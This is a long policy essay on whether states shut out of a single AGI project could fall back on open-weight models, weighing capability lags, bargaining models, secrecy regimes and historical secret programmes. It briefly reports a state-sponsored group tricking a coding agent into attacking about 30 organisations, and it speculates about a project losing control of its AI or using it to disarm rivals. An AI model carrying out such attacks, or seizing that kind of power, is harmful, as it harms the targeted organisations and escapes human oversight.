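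Naam is more sceptical in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He uses OpenAI's data on its internal work, where the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. If that is the right measure, the doubling time is longer and a four-month lag means a smaller difference in capability. But he has little data from Anthropic, the company that METR studied, so he and METR could both be right about the companies they looked at.

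Zvi notes that the acceleration at Anthropic is clear only when its unreleased models are included. A state that looked only at public models might find a four-month lag and a four-month doubling time, and conclude that it was behind by a factor of 2. If the leader's internal models were doubling in capability every two months, and the leader held each one back for two months before release, the total lag would be six months and the factor would be 8.

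## Whether a short lag makes exclusion tolerable

If open-weight models stayed about four months behind even after a single project had taken over the frontier, an excluded state could always run something close to the best model. Whether that is enough depends on what the state wants the model for and whether it needs anything else from the project.

### Level-dependent and rival-dependent uses

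A country might want good AI because it is useful, or the best AI because its competitors and enemies will have it. Leicht treats these as separate arguments, and *Against Comparative Advantage* makes nearly the same distinction. According to that essay, AI's general usefulness is a reason to secure a capable model, but only competition is a reason to insist on a frontier one.

A use is level-dependent if its value depends on how good the model is, regardless of what models others have. Translation, tutoring and medical diagnosis are mostly level-dependent. Other uses are rival-dependent, meaning their value depends on keeping up with rivals, as in cyber defence, military planning, competitive markets and discoveries that a company wants to patent.

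Take an invented health service that each year scans 10,000 people who have a treatable cancer. The open-weight model is as good as the frontier was four months ago:

| Who reads the scans | Cancers found |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 8,000 |
| Doctors with the open-weight model | 9,100 |
| Doctors with the project's newest model | 9,200 |

The fallback delivers 1,100 of the 1,200 extra diagnoses. Missing the other 100 is a serious loss, but the project's refusal deprives the country of only a twelfth of the benefit, and nobody there gets sicker because a hospital abroad has a better model. If the frontier stalls at 9,500, the open-weight model reaches the same level four months later and the loss ends.

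Suppose the control software for the same country's power grid has 100 serious flaws that nobody has found. The open-weight model finds 40 of them, and the grid's engineers fix all 40. An attacker with the project's newest model finds the same 40 and 20 more. The attacker can break in through any one of those 20.

Four months later the state downloads a model that finds those 20 flaws, but by then the attacker's next model has found another 20. The grid is still exposed, even though the state's model has improved a good deal. This ends only if the software runs out of flaws before the engineers add new ones. The numbers are invented, but Kimi K3's results on ExploitBench suggest that a real gap could easily be wider.

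The open-weight model is still worth having here. An attacker with only the same model finds nothing, because the engineers have already fixed every flaw it can find. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, call a trailing capability "a floor, not parity". They point out that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first, doesn't need a frontier model. The AI-run attacks analysts have seen so far exploited unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services. For now, a poor state would probably gain more from fixing those than from a newer model.

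But that advice depends on who is attacking. In 2025 a state-sponsored group tricked Anthropic's coding agent into attacking about 30 organisations, and Anthropic estimates that the agent did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Attackers can therefore misuse a closed model through ordinary accounts even if the state they are attacking is denied access to it. Timing can matter too. In July 2025 Google's Big Sleep agent found a critical flaw, known only to attackers, in the database engine SQLite, and developers patched it before anyone exploited it. Finding the flaw four months later might well have been too late.

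Many uses mix the two kinds. Suppose a company with access to the project's model patents a drug in January, and a company in an excluded state designs the same molecule in May. Patients in the excluded state can still take the drug, so for them the discovery is level-dependent, but the second company gets nothing for its work and may have to pay for a licence.

A use can also change from one kind to the other. Reading tax returns, for example, stops being level-dependent once taxpayers' advisers have better models than the tax office. Leicht worries that governments will receive more AI-written filings, legal challenges and public comments than they can process with weaker models. He also expects ordinary industries to become more like high-frequency trading, where firms spend heavily to gain microseconds. That prediction seems too strong for most markets, at least for now. Even *Against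 Comparative Advantage*, which recommends that middle powers seek frontier access, acknowledges that such access won't decide every market and that adoption also matters.

### What a fallback is worth in a negotiation

The project might offer access on conditions instead of refusing it. *Against Comparative Advantage* cites reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Japanese government on a visit that selected Japanese banks would get Anthropic's Mythos. A state in Japan's position could get a better deal if it already had a good open-weight model running, though how much better is unclear.

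Bargaining theory gives two answers. Suppose a deal between the project and a state outside it would create 100 units of value for them to divide, and they have equal bargaining power. Without a deal, the project gets nothing and the state gets d, the value of its fallback.

The mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950 that the two sides will choose the division that maximises the product of their gains over having no deal. If the state's share is x, that product is

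(x − d) × (100 − x)

which is largest at

x = 50 + d/2

The state gets the value of its fallback, d, and the two sides split the remaining 100 − d equally. A fallback worth 40 raises the state's share from 50 to 70.

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, reach a different result for alternatives that a bargainer can take up only by leaving the negotiation. Without a fallback, the state would get 50. If its fallback is worth 40, leaving would lose it 10, so the project can ignore a threat to leave. If the fallback is worth 60, the project has to offer 60, and no more, to keep the state from leaving. The state therefore gets the larger of 50 and d, the value of its fallback.

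| Value of the fallback (d) | State's share under Nash's solution | State's share under the outside-option rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 40 | 70 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| 80 | 90 | 80 |

So under the second rule, a weak fallback changes nothing. In an experiment by Binmore and colleagues, students at the London School of Economics bargained with each other, and the rule predicted the results better than Nash's formula did.

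Which rule applies depends on when the state can use its alternative. *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* (Wickelgren, 2004) explains this with the sale of a house. A second buyer's offer is an outside option, because the seller can't collect that buyer's money until she breaks off with the first. Living in the house is an inside option, because she can do it while she haggles. *Inside Options* (Muthoo, 1999) defines an inside option as what a bargainer receives while the two sides temporarily disagree.

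An open-weight model that already runs in a country's hospitals and ministries is an inside option. The state benefits from it while talks continue, so it is in less of a hurry to sign. According to Wickelgren, Nash's formula suits this case, and under that formula even a weak fallback improves the state's deal. The London experiment tested outside options, so it doesn't count against this.

But if a state has downloaded the weights without having the chips to run them, and would buy chips and move its systems over only after giving up on the project, its fallback is an outside option, and a value of 40 would get it nothing extra. The same is true of a state that has to stop using Chinese models before the project will negotiate with it. Governments that want bargaining power from open weights should therefore be using them regularly before negotiations start.

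The value of d depends on the mix of uses. Suppose 60 of the 100 units come from level-dependent uses and 40 from rival-dependent ones, and the open-weight model delivers 90% of the first and 10% of the second. Then d is 58, and the state's share under Nash's solution is 79. If the split is instead 20 and 80, d is 26 and the share is 63. The fallback is therefore less useful to states that have more to fear from a rival.

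All these figures assume that the project gets nothing without a deal, which is generous to the state. Leicht notes that a supplier can easily put the computing power that would have served foreign customers to other work, such as its own training runs. If that is worth e to the project, the state's share becomes

50 + (d − e)/2

With d and e both at 40, the state is back at 50.

The project may also be able to punish the state for refusing a deal. Suppose it could do 60 units of damage to the state, by blocking chip supplies or attacking its networks, at no loss to itself. A state with a fallback worth 40 would then be left with −20 if there were no deal, and its share of a deal would fall to 40. That is less than it would get if it had no fallback and the project couldn't threaten it.

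The United Arab Emirates shows how dependence on foreign chips can weaken an open-weight fallback. It has its own family of open-weight models, Falcon. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it nonetheless accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a large AI campus, which uses American chips.

### Dependence as a lack of alternatives

The sociologist Richard Emerson gave a similar account of power, without the algebra, in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He argued that one party's power over another is the second's dependence on the first. That dependence grows with how much the weaker party wants what the stronger one controls, and shrinks with how easily it can get the same thing elsewhere.

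Open-weight models give an excluded state an alternative, but only for things that a slightly older model can do. Emerson described other ways for a weaker party to correct an imbalance of power. It can learn to want less, become more valuable to the stronger party, or join with others so that the stronger party has fewer alternatives. The Netherlands is already valuable to every AI project because the Dutch company ASML leads the world in the machines that make advanced chips. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that withholding such a product gives a middle power leverage in a confrontation only if it can endure American retaliation, and that few could.

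The economist Albert Hirschman made a related argument about trade in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He thought that the power to interrupt trade depends on how much the partner gains from it and on how long and painful the partner's adjustment would be. He studied Germany's prewar trade with its smaller neighbours in south-eastern Europe. By 1938, more than half of Bulgaria's exports went to Germany, but they made up only a tiny share of Germany's imports, so Germany could have stopped the trade with little harm to itself.

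How hard it is to adjust matters a good deal for software. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, businesses that had built the models into their work had to stop in the middle of tasks. Open-weight models existed, but they were little use to a company that had never set one up. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend storing the weights domestically, keeping enough computing capacity to run them and regularly practising the switch for critical work. A cut-off would then make services worse without stopping them.

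They also give a much larger example of states paying for an alternative. The United States kept the ability to deny others its GPS signal in a crisis. Europe responded by building a rival system, Galileo, because its governments did not want to rely on an American promise, even as allies. China also built its own system, and Russia restored its old one. Together, the three systems cost tens of billions of dollars.

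Emerson and Hirschman explain how a state can avoid having to obey its supplier. Their accounts are of little help to a state whose supplier might attack it. A country could not depend on the project for its models at all and still have no defence against what the project does with better ones.

### Why exclusion might be tolerable

Few people defend exclusion from a single project in itself. The arguments for it come mostly from writing about today's markets, and would have to hold in a much harsher setting.

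Woodward and Rogoyski's best argument is that no government can switch off a model that a state has already downloaded. The project also has less reason to refuse a state access if refusal would barely hurt that state. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the states that do best will be those "that arrange never to be helpless". But they don't quite claim that a fallback is enough, since they also want states to have assured access to sufficient capability.

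In a joint statement in July 2026, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral, Mozilla and other companies with a stake in open models warned that concentrating capability in a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. They also argued that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. This is a good argument for letting a hospital download Kimi K3. But it counts against relying on open models as a fallback for states outside a single project, because a state whose opponent has the newest model would lack the comparable model that the companies think it needs.

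The argument about prices is stronger. According to Business Standard, Mozilla reports that GPT-4-level performance cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs $0.40 now. Mozilla attributes much of this fifty-fold fall to open models, particularly Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek's, which it says forced competitors to cut prices in 2024. Better chips and algorithms would have lowered the cost anyway, and Mozilla advocates for open models, so they may have contributed less than it claims.

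An open-weight model would limit what even a monopolist could charge. Suppose a ministry gets $10 million of value a year from the project's model, and $9 million from an open-weight one that costs $1 million to run. The open-weight model would give it a net $8 million a year, so it would pay the project at most $2 million. If the ministry had no alternative, the project could charge nearly $10 million. This limit applies only to level-dependent uses, where the two models are worth similar amounts.

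Leicht is sceptical of open models, but they could help with the risks he lists for importers. A supplier may keep raising its prices, ration its service when computing power is scarce, or cut the customer off. Open weights help with rising prices, and with rationing if the state has its own chips. In case of a cutoff, Leicht suggests that European allies might jointly keep a company like Mistral going as a fallback. He expects its models to be behind the frontier but thinks they would still be worth having in an emergency.

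### What a downloaded model cannot do

The case against accepting exclusion starts with the possibility that the project becomes a de facto world government. *AGI and World Government* (2026), by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what would happen if the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) then progressed very quickly to superintelligence. AGI is roughly AI that matches people at most intellectual work. In that scenario, someone in the project would have to decide what its systems should obey, and by default the governing board would make the final decision.

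An excluded state can run an open-weight model that trails the frontier, but it has no seat on the project's board, so it cannot vote on how fast the project goes, which safety tests it requires or whose instructions its systems follow. If the project loses control of its AI, the damage won't be confined to member states, and even an excellent fallback does not reduce that risk.

The security problem is more direct. Forethought speculates that such a project could raise an army very quickly, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and sabotage anyone else's attempt to build superintelligence. If capability doubled every month, a model four months behind would be 16 times less capable than the project's and offer little protection. Forethought stresses that all this depends on how fast progress is, how long it lasts and how concentrated it is. If progress is slow, a state with a nearly current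 model, a competent army and some allies may be about as safe as it is today. Writers may often disagree about whether exclusion is tolerable because they expect progress to happen at different speeds.

Forethought's earlier note, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), argues that a single project would probably give the rest of the world less access to advanced AI, because it wouldn't face the competition that pushes companies to sell better products sooner and to more people. The project could license many companies to adapt and resell its models, but a licensing policy is easier to reverse than competition. Forethought guesses that centralising Western AGI development would do more harm than good, largely because it would concentrate power, but is very unsure.

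Open-weight developers a few months behind would restore some of this competition. They would also keep technical expertise outside the project, which could help expose malpractice. But they couldn't examine the project's best systems. And a government that could buy a slightly worse product would gain no power over the maker of the better one.

A state that falls back on open-weight models also depends on the companies that publish them. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that these companies may stop publishing their best models, which cost billions to develop and could be dangerous. It argues that even if Chinese companies continue, their models are least trustworthy in national security, where the frontier matters most, and that American companies won't publish anything that competes with their own closed products.

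A lag that stays short answers the first objection and most of the third, but not the second. The publisher also still chooses which capabilities to include in the released model. Recent Chinese models had weaker hacking skills than their developers could have given them, so a state may be four months behind in general but much further behind in the skills it was worried about, whose value depends on what rivals have.

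Woodward and Rogoyski add that the United States might restrict which Chinese open-weight models its companies and allies can use. A state that planned to switch from American services to Chinese weights could then depend on Washington for access to both. It could keep the copies it already had, but after a year they would be 16 months behind the frontier instead of four.

A decent fallback can also make a government complacent. The Tony Blair Institute warns that governments must not use sovereignty as an excuse to avoid frontier AI. Leicht fears that officials with a national model will keep telling themselves the problem is under control, and will force second-rate tools on everyone to protect that model. He gives the example of the French civil service, where people supposedly spend the first five minutes of meetings trying to log into a state-approved alternative to Zoom, then use the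 phone. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), he thinks the impulse towards sovereignty leaves such countries on a "permanent periphery". He is writing mostly about models that countries build themselves, but a downloaded one could have the same effect on a minister who wants to avoid a difficult negotiation.

### What a state would still have to negotiate for

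If the lag is short, open-weight models can replace most of the access that an excluded state loses, but not a share in the project's decisions or protection from the project and its members. A state needs an agreement for those, and the best use of a good fallback may be to get one, because a government that doesn't need to negotiate for cheap access can use its bargaining power to seek influence and protection instead.

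Chatham House advises states that align with a superpower to put the terms in writing, including access guarantees and when either side may suspend the arrangement. Woodward and Rogoyski want published criteria for restrictions, advance consultation and exemptions for allies. These proposals mostly concern access, so they would make a refusal of access less likely and less sudden but would not give the excluded state a vote.

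Forethought goes further, recommending that outsiders receive major benefits and credible reassurances that the project won't violate their sovereignty later. This is partly because countries that expect a world government run by someone else might steal the project's model weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack its facilities. Forethought prefers the project's members to be a coalition of democracies with fixed, weighted votes, under an interim arrangement that they would have to renegotiate after some years. A state that joined the coalition would have decision rights, which open-weight models can't provide.

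Reassurances are hard to make credible, as the history of Galileo suggests, and they get harder to enforce as the project gets stronger. The bargaining models assume that both sides keep to the deal, but a project far enough ahead could break its promises and lose very little. A state would therefore do better to ask for votes and inspection rights early, while the project still needs its money, chips or cooperation.

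## Whether the lag would survive a secret, heavily funded project

Researchers have measured the lag only while several companies were competing to build the best model, selling access to their models and publishing some of their research. All three conditions help open-weight developers catch up. Proposals for a single project differ in which of these conditions they would end, so the future lag depends heavily on which design governments choose.

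### A project that outspends its rivals

The mildest design for such a project would leave other developers alone and buy more computing power than they can. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* estimates what a government could afford. At their peaks, the Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP and the Apollo programme about 0.8%. The same shares today would be $122 billion and $244 billion a year. Three years of spending at the Apollo rate would buy a training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations, thousands of times as many as GPT-4 used, around two years ahead of the existing trend.

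As training runs get more expensive, the same money may soon buy a smaller lead. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade on current trends, which is more than three years of Apollo-scale spending. Forethought wants the international project it proposes to fund runs 3 or 10 times larger than would otherwise happen, but admits that $10 trillion might be politically difficult.

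Building large computing clusters also takes time. In Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each tenfold increase in a developer's stock of computing power adds a year to the lead time, which delays a trillion-dollar cluster from around 2030 to around 2035. A government could avoid some of this wait by taking over existing developers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that bringing other developers into a national project could speed it up and extend its lead.

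If the project outspends everyone but isn't secret, outsiders can still read published research, hire people who leave and distil any model it sells access to, but they would still fall further behind. In the earlier rough calculation, followers had a 2.5-fold disadvantage after distillation and a lag of six months. If the leader has three times as much compute, the disadvantage grows to 7.5-fold and the lag settles at 13 or 14 months. With ten times as much, the lag is almost 22 months.

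### A project that also keeps its methods secret

In 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner described a much more closed project in *IV. The Project*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 the American government would take charge of building superintelligence, probably through contracts like those it has with Boeing. The leading companies would merge more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. People would know the project existed, since he suggests that the Senate confirm its key officials, but its methods and weights would be secret.

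*Lock Down the Labs*, another part of the series, sets out the security rules. Data centres, including those that only run finished models, would be cut off from outside networks. Staff would need security clearances, work in rooms designed to protect secrets and have much less freedom to leave.

These rules would block most of the ways open-weight developers catch up. Developers could not distil a model they cannot query, or learn from unpublished papers. DeepSeek found out which ideas had worked when OpenAI released o1, but developers outside a secret project might not learn even that. They would still have their own research and cheaper chips, though Aschenbrenner wants the project to use "every GPU we can find".

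He thinks that well-kept algorithmic secrets could easily be worth as much as having 10 to 100 times the compute. The table uses the lower figure and continues the earlier calculation, in which followers gain threefold each year from better algorithms and chips, and their budgets double.

| Leader | Followers' disadvantage | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Today's leading companies | 2.5-fold | 6 months |
| Project with 3 times the compute that sells access | 7.5-fold | 13–14 months |
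| The same project without sales | 30-fold | 23 months |
| The same project with secret methods worth a factor of 10 | 300-fold | 38 months |

The lag would take time to reach these values, because it can grow by at most one month each month. The last two rows may be too low, since followers would probably improve more slowly without the leader's papers. Aschenbrenner himself expects models "a couple years behind" to be open-sourced, which he thinks would spread the benefits of AI.

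He also predicted in 2024 that open and closed models would move much further apart within a couple of years. So far they have not, and the lag on general capability has been roughly level since early 2025. But he made an exception in case the companies' secrets leaked, and the companies have kept selling access to their models. The steady lag is therefore weak evidence of how his project would affect the gap.

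### A ban on outside training

Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose creating an international body, MAGIC, and making all other advanced AI development illegal. Only MAGIC could train models above a compute threshold, for which they suggest 10²⁴ operations. Member states would order cloud companies to prevent larger training runs. They would also keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to export chips, designs or chipmaking equipment to countries that had not signed or did not comply. *Taking control* (2023) repeats the proposal, alongside a global cap on compute.

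Every recent open-weight model with an Epoch AI training compute estimate would have broken this limit. Epoch AI puts gpt-oss-120b at 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations and Kimi K2.5 at 5.8 × 10²⁴. If training efficiency improved threefold a year, a legal run could match Kimi K2.5 after about 19 months. Hausenloy and colleagues foresee this and want MAGIC to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. The open-weight frontier would therefore stay at or very near its level on the day the ban took effect.

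The proposal may leave a loophole for existing models, because it does not specify whether the operations used in a model's original training count when the model is trained further. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking than GLM-5.2 without training a new base model. If regulators counted only the operations in the additional training, open-weight developers could keep improving old models for a while. If they also counted the original training, most improvements to recent models would be illegal.

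MAGIC would restrict the other channels too. Its scientists would sign non-disclosure agreements backed by the threat of prison, and non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar projects after they left. It would vet its research before sharing it, even with member states. Members would get a share of the benefits, starting with scientific results such as medical breakthroughs, but they would not get the weights.

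Forethought's ban would be looser, since members would need approval only for training runs above 10²⁷ operations, about 50 times the largest Chinese runs so far. If those runs grew fivefold each year, they would reach the threshold in almost two and a half years. But the project could change the threshold, so open-weight developers couldn't count on having that long.

| Way of catching up | Outspending only | Secret project | MAGIC |
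|---|---|---|---|
| Cheaper training | Open | Open | Only below the threshold |
| Published research | Open | Mostly closed | Only what MAGIC approves |
| Distillation | Open while the project sells access | Closed at first | Closed at first |
| Hiring former staff | Open | Mostly closed | Closed |
| Buying chips | Harder | Harder | Closed to non-signatories |
| Training and publishing better open-weight models | Legal | Depends on the country | Illegal above the threshold |

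The entry "depends on the country" reflects a bargain that Aschenbrenner wants to offer other states. They would share in the peaceful benefits of superintelligence in exchange for giving up their own superintelligence projects and accepting limits on uses with military potential. A state that took this offer might have to stop its companies from publishing strong models.

### Two speeds of progress

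A simple model shows what happens if the project speeds up and outsiders do not. It measures capability in months of progress at today's pace. Outsiders start L months behind. For the next T months, the project moves at s times today's pace and outsiders at r times.

The project gains sT months of progress, and outsiders gain rT. The difference between them is then

L + (s − r)T

The calendar lag is how long ago the project was where outsiders are now. Outsiders have reached a level rT − L above the project's starting point. If that is more than zero, the project passed the same level (rT − L)/s months after it started, so the calendar lag is

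T − (rT − L)/s = T(1 − r/s) + L/s

Suppose that outsiders start four months behind and keep up today's pace, while the project moves three times as fast for a year. At the end of that year, outsiders would be at the level the project had reached about 9.3 months earlier. But they would need 28 months at today's pace to reach the project's level at that point, because the project would have added 24 months to the original four-month gap.

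| Months since the project began | Calendar lag | Difference in months of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 12 |
| 8 | 6.7 | 20 |
| 12 | 9.3 | 28 |
| 24 | 17.3 | 52 |

During the first four months, the calendar lag does not change, because outsiders are still reaching levels that the frontier passed before the project began, when everyone moved at today's pace. The difference in capability triples over the same period.

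After a year, an official who knew the calendar lag and assumed that capability still doubled every four months would conclude that the project was five times ahead. It would actually be 128 times ahead, because 28 months of progress at today's pace is seven doublings. Outsiders who kept up that pace would need another 28 months to reach the level the project had already reached.

The starting lag matters much less than how fast the project and the outsiders each progress. If outsiders began eight months behind, which is the best guess for today's total lag, then after a year the lag would be 10.7 months, or 32 months of progress. The next table keeps the starting lag at four months and varies the two speeds.

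| Situation after 12 months | s | r | Calendar lag | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project speeds up, outsiders keep their pace | 3 | 1 | 9.3 | 28 |
| Secrecy also halves outsiders' pace | 3 | 0.5 | 11.3 | 34 |
| Leaks double outsiders' pace | 3 | 2 | 5.3 | 16 |
| Security rules slow the project by a tenth | 0.9 | 1 | 3.1 | 2.8 |
| Ban, with a fast project | 3 | 0 | 16 | 40 |
| Ban, with a cautious project | 0.5 | 0 | 16 | 10 |

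In the two rows with a ban, outsiders never pass the project's starting level, so the lag is L + T. If the project is cautious, the calendar lag overstates how far behind outsiders are, because the frontier advances by only ten months' worth of progress in those 16 months.

A threefold speed is an assumption, but not an extreme one, since it is the top of METR's range for how much faster progress at Anthropic already is than it used to be. A project might well fail to sustain that speed for a year, particularly if it ran short of chips.

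### What outsiders would see

Nobody outside a secret project could calculate 9.3 months or 28, because outsiders would not know its models' scores or when it reached them.

They could still publish a figure based on released models, and it would probably be reassuring. Suppose the leading closed developers join the project and stop releasing models. For the first four months, the published lag stays at about four months. Open-weight developers then match the last closed model released, and the published lag falls to zero, even though the project is by then 12 months of progress ahead.

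A foreign intelligence service might do better by watching the project's inputs. Satellite photographs, electricity use and chip orders would give some idea of the project's computing power. They would not show how good its algorithms were or how much of its research was done by AI, and these could easily matter more.

### Why outsiders might keep up

Secrets may leak faster than the project expects. RAND, an American research organisation, says that algorithmic insights are "far harder to contain" than weights, because they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's heads. A researcher can explain an idea in conversation, without having to get a file off a computer, as stealing weights requires.

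Present security is poor enough to make theft plausible. *Lock Down the Labs* describes a Google employee who copied confidential AI files into a notes app, turned them into PDFs and uploaded them to his own account. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says Chinese spies have "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. That claim is hard to verify, and a government project would be much better guarded. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who thought only something like a government project could cut the chance of a determined Chinese theft to below 10%.

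Espionage would help the state that carried it out more than other excluded states. If Chinese spies stole the project's model weights, Brazil would benefit only if China published them or sold access, and China would have the same reasons for secrecy as the project. Stolen ideas might spread more widely if they reached companies that publish weights, but the Chinese government could prevent that.

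A more promising option for excluded states is to hire researchers who refuse to join the project. Forethought expects some of the best researchers to be reluctant to work for a government project, and foreigners to be nervous about giving America sole control. People who refuse to join at the start would not know the project's later secrets, but they would know nearly everything the companies knew before it began.

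Those states could also pool their money. Forethought mentions an "Airbus for AGI", a joint programme that democracies outside the United States could threaten to build if America went ahead alone. It thinks this would be feasible only if AGI is still a fairly long way off. The threat would also be weaker against Forethought's own project. Its founding members include the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are all important to chipmaking, so the remaining states could not make the chips they needed.

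Cost is another obstacle. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that if clusters and frontier training runs come to cost tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, open-source projects will not be feasible alternatives. A coalition of rich states could pay that much, but it might keep its weights secret, which would leave poorer states no better off.

The project itself may be slow. Aschenbrenner gives 10% as an example of how much security might slow research, and thinks the security is worth the delay. At that rate, outsiders would need more than three years to close a four-month lag. Bureaucracy might slow the project more. Forethought lists it as a risk of international projects in particular, because many governments have to agree.

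MAGIC would be slow on purpose. It would first try to make models about as capable as GPT-4 provably safe, and if it failed, it would stop building and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising research could limit innovation. Outsiders could overtake such a project within a year if they were free to train their own models, which the ban is meant to prevent.

### Earlier secret programmes

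Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which had 130,000 workers at its peak, as evidence that a government can keep a large secret. The government kept the secret from the public much better than from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy.

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, 49 months later. In July 1949 the CIA still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, about four years too late. A follower may find it just as hard to judge the progress of a secret leader.

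Britain took longer than the Soviet Union to test an atomic bomb, although it had been America's partner. Under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, which Aschenbrenner offers as a model for an AGI alliance, the two countries pooled their work, and British scientists went to Los Alamos. Congress ended the sharing with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, when most of its members did not know about the agreement. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952, more than seven years after the first American test.

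AI differs from the atomic bomb in two ways that could have opposite effects on the lag. A state that stole a bomb design still needed uranium, reactors and years of construction, but a state that steals a model's weights needs only chips to run it, so the AI lag could be much shorter. However, AI might also speed up the research that extends its owner's lead, which the bomb did not do. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues more generally that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray.

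Aschenbrenner gives an example in which secrecy did more damage to a rival. In 1940 Enrico Fermi found that graphite would probably work in a reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. The German physicist Walther Bothe wrongly concluded from his own measurement in 1941 that graphite would not work, and the German project chose heavy water, which was much harder to obtain. Aschenbrenner thinks this choice doomed the project. Some historians give more weight to the cost of pure graphite and to Germany's limited effort, so the unpublished paper may have mattered less.

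Cryptography is a cleaner test of independent rediscovery because it takes little equipment. In January 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, described the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in November 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in January 1974.

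American researchers found both methods without knowing about this work. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the equivalent of Williamson's method in November 1976, 34 months later. Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman published the equivalent of Cocks's in 1977, less than four years later. GCHQ did not reveal its own work until December 1997, so for about 20 years the public did not know there had been a lag.

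The main difference from frontier AI is that a few mathematicians with pencil and paper could close this lag. GCHQ also made little use of its discovery, so it did not pull further ahead while the others caught up. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) nonetheless calls cryptography the closest precedent for open-weight models, because open-source encryption eventually spread beyond the American government's control. The comparison works well for copying a finished model but less well for training the next one, since users of encryption software never had to train anything.

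Differential cryptanalysis stayed secret for much longer. It is a method of attacking a cipher by studying how small differences between messages affect the encrypted output. IBM's researchers knew of it by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), and the NSA already knew of it. IBM strengthened the cipher against the attack and, after talking to the NSA, kept quiet about why. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published the method in 1990, and Don Coppersmith of IBM confirmed in 1994 that IBM had already known of it.

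Outsiders had the full design of DES and could see that its designers had chosen parts of it carefully, but they took about 16 years to work out why. An excluded state that received a model's weights without its training methods would be in a similar position, but it would know there was something to find. It would also have far more researchers, since very few academics worked on ciphers in the 1970s.

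| Secret | Leader | Outsiders | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 49 months |
| Atomic bomb | United States, July 1945 | Britain, October 1952 | 87 months |
| Public key exchange | GCHQ, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | 34 months |
| Public-key encryption | GCHQ, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, 1977 | Under 4 years |
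| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

Outsiders caught up each time, so a project's secrets probably wouldn't last forever. But the shortest gap was almost three years. The typical gap may be smaller, because these are famous cases and short-lived secrets rarely become famous. Even so, they give an excluded state little reason to expect the lag to stay at four months under serious secrecy.

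### Terms that would keep the fallback alive

If a secret project would lengthen the lag, excluded states could ask it to publish its older weights on fixed dates. None of the three designs includes such a rule. Aschenbrenner expects the release of models about two years old but does not require it. MAGIC would share vetted results instead of models.

Forethought's draft treaty comes closest, with a procedure for releasing weights. A release would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founding members. Equity determines the votes, and the United States would hold 52% of it, so it could block any release. Non-members would have no vote, though those in good standing would get cheap but restricted access to some models. They would lose that standing if they trained a model above the threshold without permission.

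Requiring the project to publish each model after a fixed delay would help outsiders less than it seems to. Suppose the project moves three times as fast as today and outsiders continue at today's pace. If the delay were 12 months from when a model is finished, outsiders' own models would be better than the published ones for the first 16 months. With a 24-month delay, the rule would be useless for almost three years. With a six-month delay, it would start to help in the seventh month.

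Under a complete ban, a 12-month rule would start to help after eight months and would then be the only source of better models. Excluded states should therefore care most about release dates if they are also asked to give up training.

With a fixed delay, the gap also widens as progress accelerates. At three times today's pace, a model released after 12 months would be 36 months of today's progress behind. States could instead ask for a release whenever the project's best model is a set distance ahead of the best published one. The project would then have to publish more often when it was moving fast, and would surely resist.

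Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, propose that governments require large developers to publish small "analog" models, distilled from their biggest closed models and trained in a similar way, so that outsiders can study their safety. Developers could release these without waiting for the big model to become old. A small model would also suit a state with few chips, but it would be a weak fallback for difficult work because distilled models tend to do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

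Non-members might be unable to run the weights from any of these releases, because Forethought lists the right to buy frontier chips among the benefits of membership. A treaty would have to guarantee them enough chips and allow them to fine-tune the models without breaking the training ban. It would also have to specify whether the project could remove skills such as hacking before publication.

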